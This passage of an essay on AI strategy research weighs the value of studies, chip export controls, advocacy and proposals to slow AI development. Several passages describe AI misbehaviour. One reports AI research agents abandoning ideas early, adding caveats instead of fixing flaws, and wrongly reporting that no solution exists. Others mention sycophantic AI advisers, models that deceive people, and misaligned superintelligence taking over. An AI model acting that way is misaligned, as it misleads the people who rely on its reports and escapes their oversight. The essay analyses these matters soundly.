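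This estimate is more useful to the foundation than a belief score because it indicates how much to pay, but it requires more guesses. Nobody can check how often moral research reaches the right conclusion, and philosophers disagree about whether benefits under different moral views can be measured in the same units.

### Why the estimates are unreliable

A small change in a guessed payoff can greatly change a study's value. The table shows the value of the 80% study of the national laboratory if a race would do more or less harm than the group assumed. The benefit stays at 100 and the starting probability at 0.6.

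| Harm in an unfavourable world | Best choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Act | 0 |
| 80 | Act | 13.6 |
| 150 | Either | 36 |
| 300 | Do nothing | 24 |
| 600 | Do nothing | 0 |

At 30 the laboratory is worth founding even after an unfavourable report, and at 600 founding it is no better than doing nothing even after a favourable one. People who disagree about how bad a race would be could therefore reach very different views of the same study without any of them making an arithmetic error.

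The group can at least try several figures for a payoff, but it can't do this for an option nobody has thought of, such as the overlooked subsidy for existing developers.

The probabilities are also doubtful, because there is little evidence on how accurately people make conditional forecasts, or any forecasts that reach decades ahead. In the *Conditional Trees* surveys, some superforecasters at first gave impossible answers, implying that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. Their views could also change quickly. Between July 2023 and the follow-up survey in early 2024, one raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%. Most of the scores are from 2023, and many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved earlier since then, so the same people might rank the questions differently now.

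In August 2024 the institute opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasters on the website Metaculus, in a series called *Conditional Trees* (2024). A larger group may give steadier scores. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest asking the original participants again once the questions about 2030 are settled, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. That would be a good test of the method, but the results would come too late for anyone choosing research projects now.

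Adding up the values of related questions is also a mistake. Suppose the advocacy group buys two studies of the laboratory, each right 80% of the time. Either study alone is worth 13.6. If their errors are independent, the pair is worth about 18.1, well below the sum of 27.2. If both rely on the same interviews and make the same errors, the second study adds nothing.

The superforecasters also treated questions as overlapping. Seven of them considered every combination of four high-scoring events: the million deaths, the loss of ordinary freedoms, the cheap pathogen and the power-seeking AI. If all four happened, they would become 10.7 times as worried about extinction as they already were. Multiplying the separate average increases for the four events would give a factor of about 1,400. The two surveys averaged the answers in different ways, so overlap can't explain the whole gap. But people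 would learn much of the same information from each of these disasters.

When the stakes are astronomical, estimates of a study's value can grow without limit. Suppose a funder estimates that 10 quadrillion people might live in the future. A study that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives in expectation and seem worth almost any price. But the same money could fund a safety programme that protects the same people. If the programme would lower the chance of extinction by two in a billion, it is twice as good as the study, however many people might live.

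If the study also had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction by revealing something dangerous, its expected benefit would disappear. The funder therefore has to compare two tiny probabilities, and nobody can estimate either with any accuracy.

### Ranking questions and rejecting them

Rough estimates can be enough to show that no plausible answer to a question would change a decision, even if the stakes are multiplied by a quadrillion. The group can check whether any realistic result would move its estimate across its threshold of 0.44. Before rejecting a study because none would, it should check whether other reasonable guesses about the payoffs would move the threshold far enough to change that conclusion.

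Ranking the questions that remain is harder. A funder could calculate each question's value under several sets of payoffs and prefer those that do well under most. The institute's results suggest that it should take large differences in value seriously and ignore small ones. It should also reconsider some questions that did badly in a quick first round, since the experts thought well of one that the institute had reinstated at random.

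The estimates also take time and money. The institute needed 24 interviews, a team of question writers and several surveys to score fewer than two dozen questions. McCaslin and colleagues think the full process suits only important topics with plenty of research money. For a $20,000 study, it is probably enough to spend an afternoon writing down the options, the threshold between them and the result that would cross it.

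## What has AI strategy research changed so far?

By 2026, people had been studying AI strategy for more than a decade, so there are past results to examine as well as estimates of what an answer might be worth. These results are hard to interpret. A policy may resemble an earlier study because officials used the study, or because both were responses to the same events. Even officials who follow a study closely may make a bad decision.

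### A disappointed funder

Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, and since about 2015 the funder had struggled to find enough good uses for its money. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he blamed this partly on the field's lack of agreement about intermediate goals. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, though perhaps only because more people had been in the field long enough to form a view. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to clarify the goals, but he wasn't sure the field understood them much better as a result.

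He did find some research since 2015 especially informative:

- work on timelines by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, including OpenAI's studies of how AI systems improve as developers use more computing power;
- work on the supply chain for computer chips by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University;
- *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of simulated human minds.

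Open Philanthropy had produced or paid for much of this work, so Muehlhauser was not a neutral judge of it. Strikingly little of it resembles the disentanglement research Flynn had hoped for, and most of it consists of forecasts, measurements and a map of an industry. Muehlhauser's explanation of the field's difficulties suggests why. He found it hard to define projects that would clarify the goals and that people could do without sharing his concern for the very long term, whereas an economist or an engineer can study chip factories without that concern.

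In the comments, a reader who had helped governments with long-term decisions disagreed that people had tried and failed. The reader thought hardly anyone had tried, because published work contained few of the basic steps that planners take in other fields, such as listing possible goals, testing them against several scenarios or running exercises. People at four of the main research organisations had told the reader that nobody was doing this sort of policy research. The reader had also found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as equipping people with influence over AI to make good decisions when they need to.

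Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private over the years, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Not everyone agreed even with a goal like the reader's, though some objected only that it wouldn't matter much.

His reply explains the disagreement but doesn't make the private work look better. Research that persuades only those who already agree with it changes few decisions. Keeping it private also prevents others from finding out whether the arguments were weak or the audience was stubborn. The objectors who merely thought the reader's goal unimportant needed a comparison with other uses of the money, not more research on whether the goal was harmful.

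### A survey overtaken by events

A late-2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, supplied some of what this reader had found missing. It put 53 possible intermediate goals in a single list. Just under half of the people invited responded, and they also described their theories of victory and said when they expected transformative AI and how much risk they thought it posed.

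Rethink Priorities' public announcement describes the questions but gives no results, so the public material shows which goals people in the field were considering but not which ones they favoured. Readers first had to request access to a folder containing a summary. In July 2023 one of the organisers opened it to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits, and partly because so many people had asked for access that the folder had reached its limit. Readers still had to follow rules about sharing what they found, according to the comments on the announcement.

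The list was useful in itself. Two training programmes put the report on their reading lists, and one newcomer said it had made clear how many different things there were to work on. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just as the survey ended, and Rethink Priorities didn't announce the report until the following March. One of the organisers wrote that ChatGPT and later events had "majorly changed the landscape", for instance by giving policies a chance they hadn't had before. The organiser added that readers might notice some odd omissions.

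Some strategic information goes out of date much faster than the rest. An estimate of which laws a legislature would consider can become useless within weeks. A judgement about whether a law would reduce the danger probably lasts longer, because it depends more on how companies behave than on the news. A good definition or list of options may be useful for many years. ChatGPT mostly affected the information that goes out of date fastest, which is also what a funder needs when deciding where to spend money this year.

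The advocacy group can allow for this when it values its study of the national laboratory. At a starting probability of 0.6, a study that is right 80% of the time is worth 13.6. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an event before the decision makes the study no better than a coin toss, and that the group can't tell whether it has happened. The study is then right only 72.5% of the time, and its value falls to 6.7. If the chance of such an event is about 50%, the study is worth nothing.

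If the group can recognise an outdated report and ignore it, a 25% chance that the report is outdated only lowers the value to 10.2. Researchers can therefore make their work more valuable, with little effort, by explaining which facts their conclusions depend on.

### From chip research to export controls

Of all the field's research, the work at CSET has the clearest connection to a major decision. Saif Khan and his colleagues there studied which companies and countries supplied what China needed to make advanced chips. Khan argued publicly for export controls, and CSET sent comments to the Commerce Department office that administers them. Jason Matheny, the think tank's founding director, told a congressional committee in September 2020 that the United States and its allies should restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Flynn, who in 2017 had wanted most policy to wait, wrote a CSET brief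 in February 2020 that favoured tighter controls. In 2021 Khan and Matheny both went to work in the White House.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced controls on chip exports to China. They stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips there, as *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the government worked back along the supply chain, restricting the chips, then the software and machinery for designing and making them, and finally the components of the machinery. This is roughly how someone would use a map like CSET's.

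So far this is only a sequence of events, but people involved have also described how the decision came about. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that he soon began hearing from White House officials, and that two of them, Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, met him for breakfast. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to carrying out the chip strategy. According to the article, scholars who join a government rarely see their ideas put into practice so quickly.

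This is good evidence that people from the research world influenced the policy, but weaker evidence that their research did, because nobody in these accounts names a study that changed an official's mind. Other people were also pushing for similar policies. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, an architect of the controls. A national commission on AI had recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The government might well have restricted chip exports without CSET, though probably later or less precisely.

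Researchers influenced the decision by taking government jobs and helping to make it themselves, whereas in value-of-information models a researcher reports to someone else who decides. This is some support for Flynn's advice to get into positions of influence, although the researchers did not wait for the overall strategic picture to become clear before acting.

Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, approved of the decision's timing, though they wrote only two months after the announcement and Wolf was a fellow at CSET. The administration could have spent longer persuading allies to join, which mattered because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential chipmaking machines. But a delay would have given Chinese companies more time to stock up. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in 2023, so acting alone at first did not stop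 them from joining.

The controls also came several weeks before ChatGPT. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, one speaker credited the administration with foresight, because few people outside the AI companies then believed that adding data and computing power would keep making AI systems much stronger. As the title suggests, though, being right about AI did not guarantee that the administration would hold China back.

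By 2025, scholars disagreed about how well the chip export controls were working. Steinfeld (2025) thought they appeared to have significantly affected the Chinese chip industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks for lessons in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War. It questions whether the chip controls are as powerful as advocates claim and whether the debate has overlooked some of their costs.

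Critics often say the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* reports that much of this effort had already begun because earlier American action against the Chinese company ZTE had alarmed China's leaders. One American official rated China's determination before October 2022 as an eleven on a scale of one to ten. Chhabra gives a similar answer in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, though he has an obvious interest in defending the policy. If they are right, the controls can't have added much to China's motivation.

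The controls have also been easier to weaken than Flynn's argument about path dependence suggests. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how, by August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive was negotiating directly with President Trump, who left open the possibility of selling China a downgraded version of a more advanced chip.

None of this settles what an AI strategist most wants to know, which is whether the controls make a catastrophe less likely. Sullivan had spoken of imposing costs on adversaries, and Steinfeld judged the controls partly by that aim, but a policy can badly damage China's chip industry without making the arrival of advanced AI any safer. The controls might give more careful developers time to prepare, or make an agreement between the American and Chinese governments harder to reach. CSET's supply-chain research helped to show where the United States could apply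 pressure, but it can't show whether that pressure will reduce the risk.

The size of the influence is therefore a poor measure of its value. Suppose the research raised the chance of the controls from 50% to 70%, and the controls had the same payoffs as the national laboratory, +100 or −80. If the controls had a 60% chance of being beneficial, their expected value was 28, and the research contributed a fifth of that, or 5.6. If the chance was only 40%, their expected value was −8, and the research contributed −1.6.

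### Proposals when attention rose

In April 2023, Muehlhauser wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that much had changed since his earlier pessimism, and listed 12 policy goals that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. The first two were export controls on the most capable AI models and a requirement for security features in cutting-edge chips. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and objected that the chip proposal sounded like a plan for complete surveillance of computers.

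The list was well timed. According to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*, Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI in June 2023, President Biden issued a wide-ranging executive order in October, and four senators held nine forums on the subject towards the end of the year. But the timing doesn't show that any of these politicians used Muehlhauser's ideas. The order came six months after his list, when many other people were also making proposals.

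There is some testimony that advocates influenced the order. In May 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. A commenter on the post recalled that advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them or began preparing to. The director didn't dispute this and criticised the advocates for going around Congress. Neither named a particular proposal or a study behind it. So advocates plausibly affected the order, but it is much less clear whether strategy research did.

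They also disagreed about whether the order had helped. CAIP's director thought it would have reduced the risk only slightly, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. He also thought an order backed by only one party made it harder to pass the laws that needed to follow. The commenter had welcomed the order at the time, because it drew attention to safety tests and made regulating AI training a respectable subject. Having to report bad results also gives a company a strong reason to improve them.

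Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after about 15 months. Flynn had worried that an early policy would be hard to reverse, but this one was not. The partisan hostility may have outlasted the order. The commenter thought the order had created lasting Republican opposition to AI regulation, while others in the discussion thought the opposition was weak and advocates could overcome it. The advocacy group would need to consider whether hostility could also outlast its national laboratory before relying on a repeal to limit the damage.

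### More advocates or more researchers?

CAIP's director argued that the field had enough usable proposals but too few people promoting them. He had counted about 202 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and only 56 advocates. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, because most of the problem was AI companies' bad incentives, which people already understood but could change only through politics.

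He wanted developers to get a second opinion before releasing models that cost a billion dollars. The opinion could come from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, a lawyer worried about liability, or an employee with whistleblower protection. He estimated that CAIP's fairly strict proposals would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, less than 1% of its revenue in 2025. For comparison, a law with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would have an expected benefit of $1 trillion if each life were worth $1 million.

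In value-of-information terms, he was saying that the field had become so confident in some policies that no realistic study would change its support for them. The advocacy group is in this position when its probability is 0.8, because the 80% study of the laboratory is then worth nothing. Such confidence is plausible for a rule requiring a second opinion, which is cheap and unlikely to start a race. But he also claimed that any of a wide range of regulations would be better than the present situation. The $1 trillion estimate can't support this, because an equally small chance that a law would cause a billion deaths would cancel the benefit.

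His argument about staff numbers doesn't depend on that estimate. Research does more good when there are more advocates to use it. Suppose the field's results are proportional to the number of advocates times the square root of the number of researchers. With 56 advocates and 202 researchers, the product is about 800. The best split of the same number of people, 172 advocates and 86 researchers, raises it to about 1,600.

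But the formula assumes that only advocates use research. The director's count left out government employees, and researchers who had joined the government were largely responsible for the chip controls. If officials often use research directly, or researchers often become officials, the existing balance is less wasteful than it looks. Researchers and advocates are also not interchangeable, because many good researchers would be poor lobbyists.

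The director also thought there was no time to wait, because even a bill with massive support, introduced in May 2025, might not produce working regulations until October 2027. Building that support first would take about three years, pushing the date to 2030. If that support already existed, a bill introduced at the end of 2026 would produce working regulations around May 2029. That is well before Ord's median date for transformative AI, but after the date when the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers.

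Other people questioned parts of the argument:

- A month before the post appeared, a reader of a similar appeal, *Protesting Now for AI Regulation might be more Impactful than AI Governance*, doubted that the policies were mostly worked out. Much of the technical side of governance still needed solutions.
- The policy writer Anton Leicht had warned that a failed campaign can strengthen the opposition. If even California rejected a modest AI safety bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for one was weak. CAIP's director answered that companies would oppose such a bill whenever it appeared. Four of them (Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon) had 299 federal lobbyists between them, so a bill could not slip through unnoticed.
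- Another reader thought that number was misleading, because many lobbyists work for several clients, and one firm had represented both OpenAI and a safety group. The director replied that he was counting people who might notice a bill, not measuring their influence.
- Someone else agreed that companies wouldn't leave the United States to escape regulation, but thought that some investment might go elsewhere.

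The first reply is the most damaging because it concerns the supply of usable proposals. An auditor needs a test that detects the danger, and a campaign can't produce one. Leicht's warning looks weaker now that California has passed SB 53, its disclosure law, a year after the governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

CAIP's director had a stake in the outcome. Most of the field's large funders had turned CAIP down, and *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his summary of the series that includes the post, describes the opening post as partly a fundraiser for CAIP. The researchers who ask for more research have a similar stake.

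The "No longer endorsed" label on Flynn's essay isn't evidence for either side, because it doesn't show which of his claims he has given up.

### Is the field still immature?

The argument for advocacy has become more popular since then. In a February 2026 survey, leaders in AI safety named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of work in France, cites the survey in a mid-2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The post mainly argues that companies and governments aren't applying the good practices that already exist. Beard (2026), in *Advocacy to shape the trajectory of AI*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that advocates bring about real change.

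As evidence, CeSIA's head cited SaferAI's scores for how well AI companies manage risk. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%, while a company that combined the industry's best practices would score 59%. So it seems companies could do much better with what they already know. But the scores are also evidence against the post's title, because 41 of the 65 points Anthropic lacks are for things no company does yet. Some of those may need only money or commitment, while others may need research.

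CeSIA's head thinks the field knows enough to act, but also says that research should continue, especially on open questions such as whether AI systems can have feelings. In the same post, they concede that some types of AI regulation might do more harm than good, a doubt Muehlhauser also had in 2021.

AI strategy researchers have listed many more possible policies since a reader complained to Muehlhauser that nobody was doing so. By early 2023, one researcher had gathered 443 ideas, many from private documents. The reading list *AI policy ideas* points to several such collections, including Muehlhauser's 12 ideas and the Rethink Priorities survey. Newcomers can now find something to work on in these collections.

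The field is also larger than the roughly 60 people Clarke guessed in 2022. The head of CeSIA cites a 2025 count of around 500 people working in AI safety outside technical research, though the two figures probably don't cover the same kinds of work.

Publications have multiplied as well. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) examined writing on all global catastrophes, with AI as the largest concern, and found about 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. But a small group of authors wrote many of them, and most of the work came from the United States and Britain. Jehn and colleagues still saw a need for new conferences and possibly new journals.

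Whether outsiders take up a field's questions is a better test of its influence than how much its members publish, and the evidence on that is mixed. CeSIA's head searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. About a third mentioned "cyber", but only 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". However, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. That increase may be due more to ChatGPT and its successors than to any strategist's work.

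Strategists also still disagree about what governments should do. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building their ability to act later. This resembles Arrow and Fisher's advice to keep a choice open. CeSIA's head wants a serious regulatory regime, preferably an international one, and thinks it would probably remove most of the risk. Both positions are compatible with measures that keep governments better informed, so advocates of disclosure rules could probably get support from either side.

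There is no such common ground on measures that would change who leads in AI or how fast it develops. CSET's researchers wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, while the strategy that CeSIA's head favours depends on the two countries reaching an agreement. If the advocacy group asked about its national laboratory today, it would find more people to ask than in 2017 and much better information about chips, but probably no more agreement about whether to build the laboratory.

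## Should strategic questions be left to later AI systems, or time bought to answer them?

The advocacy group's main reason not to spend years studying its laboratory is that it may lose the chance to act before it finishes. It could try to get an answer sooner, perhaps with help from AI. It could also press for slower AI development to gain time.

Suppose the window has a 15% chance of closing in each year that it is still open. At the original probability of 0.6, acting now is worth 28, and deciding with the study's help is worth 41.6 if the window stays open. Waiting for a five-year study is then worth

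0.85⁵ × 41.6 ≈ 18.5,

so the group should act now. If AI assistance cut the study to one year without making it less accurate, waiting would be worth 35.4. If slower AI development instead halved the yearly chance of closure to 7.5%, waiting for the five-year study would be worth 28.2, which is about break-even.

The slowdown adds nearly 10 to the value of waiting, but the group gains only 0.2 from it, because it could already have had 28 by acting at once. The faster study gains it 7.4. With both, waiting is worth 38.5, a gain of 10.5, so extra time does more for people who can learn quickly. If nobody studies the laboratory during the extra time, waiting is never better than acting, however long the window stays open. (A slowdown might still make AI itself safer, which these figures leave out.)

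### Leaving questions to more capable systems

Some people would leave most strategic questions until AI can answer them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out this view before criticising it. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave other problems for later. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and work on those problems will have been wasted. If it is aligned, it can solve them better than people can.

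MacAskill and Moorhouse accept leaving some problems to later AI systems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs without its help does good only until then. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, since it will probably arrive late. In 2014, Bostrom advised leaving timeless questions to more capable minds for similar reasons.

But even a perfect answer can come too late. If a future AI system could tell the advocacy group for certain whether the laboratory would do good, deciding with its help would be worth 60. With a 15% yearly chance of closure, that value falls to 31.3 after four years and 26.6 after five. The group shouldn't wait longer than about four years and eight months, even for such a system.

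Some problems will also arise before AI can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a small group using moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence probably couldn't restore the balance of power, because the same people would control it.

Other problems will arrive late, but people can influence them only early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Negotiating treaties and setting up new institutions takes years, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives hold their posts for years, so decisions made now affect who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

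Sometimes people can reach an agreement only because they lack information. The United States and China might agree today that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits. Each would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a single decision-maker.

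The national laboratory question is a poor one to defer, because the laboratory would affect who controls advanced AI and how rival governments behave. A more philosophical question, such as how much weight to give people who may live centuries from now, could wait longer, as long as nobody makes an irreversible choice in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest deliberately delaying some choices, which is Arrow and Fisher's argument about wild land on a larger scale. For example, governments could agree not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System until they can use superintelligence to think about how to govern it.

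Leaving questions to later AI systems also takes preparation. AI can help sooner if people have already collected the relevant data and written well-defined questions. Procurement or privacy rules may prevent officials from using AI advice at a critical moment, and a sycophantic AI adviser would only confirm what a politician already believed. Flynn's disentanglement research could be especially valuable because thousands of AI agents could now work on a well-defined question at once, if they are good enough to answer it.

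### Can AI do research without a checkable answer?

Most tests of AI research use tasks that a computer can score, such as making a small model train faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Both papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's data have changed. The researchers gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

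The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had asked colleagues for predictions, and most had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Yet the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting over. The agent working on changed data tried several signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work.

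An agent doing strategy research might examine six ways of founding a laboratory without provoking rivals, find problems with all of them, and mistakenly report that no safe way exists. An advocacy group that relied on the report would then drop a policy that might have done good.

The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI is about to improve itself into superintelligence. The researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found better data but failed in similar ways. These models are no longer the newest. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and late November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Opus 4.8 had also done better work when allowed to reason at length, so Kirgis and colleagues may get different results in their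 planned follow-up tests. The experiment is good evidence about what AI could do in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about what it will be able to do in 2027.

A more lasting reason to expect strategic questions to be difficult is that their answers are hard to check. If a computer can score every attempt, an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the best, and developers can use the scores to train it. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a reported AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody can do the same for a claim about whether a national laboratory would start a race.

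AI reviewers might eventually supply the missing judgement. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own reviewers kept rejecting the papers. The papers were bad, but a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them. The human graders had spent months on the questions and could recognise a poor answer, while experienced AI strategists can't agree on whether faster AI progress is good or bad. A funder could run the same test with unpublished strategy papers, but it would show only whether the agents satisfied the strategists, not whether either group was right.

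AI could still shorten a strategy study a great deal. Suppose three of the study's five years are spent collecting and sorting records of past state laboratories, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other two are spent on interviews and judgement, which AI does not speed up. The study then takes 2.3 years, and waiting for it is worth 28.6, barely more than acting now. Waiting for a one-year study done almost entirely by AI is worth 27.5 if the study is 70% accurate, slightly less than acting now. The study would need to be about 71% accurate to be worth waiting for, and the group would need some way of knowing that it was.

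### When AI also shortens the window

The progress that speeds up a study may also bring transformative AI sooner. If research becomes twice as fast but the window also closes twice as fast, waiting for the original five-year study is still worth only 18.5. To make waiting better than acting, AI has to speed up the study slightly more than twice as much as it speeds up the closing of the window.

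It may well do the opposite. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but that estimate was for AI development, which includes a lot of the engineering that agents do well. Nobody has measured a similar gain in strategy research. At the original rate of closure, a study has to finish within about 29 months to be worth waiting for. If AI doubles that rate, the limit falls to about 15 months, and the group would lose by waiting unless AI had also shortened the five-year study to about that length.

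### Slowing development to gain time

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter didn't call for a stop or a pause. A passage quoted by Reece (2026) says that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

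People can support building this option without knowing whether they will ever want to use it. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that without groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate later or will have to use much worse methods. His argument is strong because laying the groundwork doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. It would be weaker if governments used the letter as a reason to delay every other measure until the tools were ready.

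The signatories also said that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. The time available to the advocacy group depends mostly on the fastest developer, so a delay at one company adds little if a rival is only weeks behind.

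In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

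The case for buying time is a value-of-information argument, but mostly about technical questions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists uses for the extra time, including testing models for longer and understanding what happens inside them. Amodei also wanted more time for public debate. But two years of alignment research wouldn't show the advocacy group how rival governments would react to its laboratory, so someone would have to study that separately.

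*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

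Suppose, generously, that a 90-day wait stretches the time between new generations of models from six months to nine, so that the advocacy group's window closes a third more slowly. Waiting for the five-year study is then worth 24.2, still less than acting now. But the value of waiting for a three-year study rises from 25.5 to 30.1, so the 90-day wait would change the decision if the group had already found a way to finish the study in three years. The real effect would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep using older models during the 90 days.

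### Why people oppose a slowdown

Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance. Amodei made that response likely by combining international cooperation with tighter restrictions on chips. The restrictions might let American companies slow down without losing their lead, but they also give China less reason to join. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to accept than a limit on progress.

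Some critics worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling officials with the power to stop it, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thought rules for the largest companies would let them shut out newcomers. A limit with an expiry date would reduce both dangers, though the companies it protected might lobby to renew it.

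Others think slowing down isn't enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company came to think this was unsafe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out he was wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore say which finding should make it stop, which is a serious gap in a plan to learn from extra time.

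A slowdown might also delay public releases rather than research. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. That might prevent misuse, but it would leave strategists worse off, because companies would keep moving towards transformative AI while outsiders had less chance to study the most important systems.

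Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coldly. A law may also come too late to gain much time, since CAIP's director expected even a very popular bill to take more than two years to produce working regulations.

### What delay costs people now alive

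Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked how much delay would be good for people who are alive today, leaving future generations aside. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never doing so, launching would lengthen their expected lives whenever

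(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives the best delay in Bostrom's model for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
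| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
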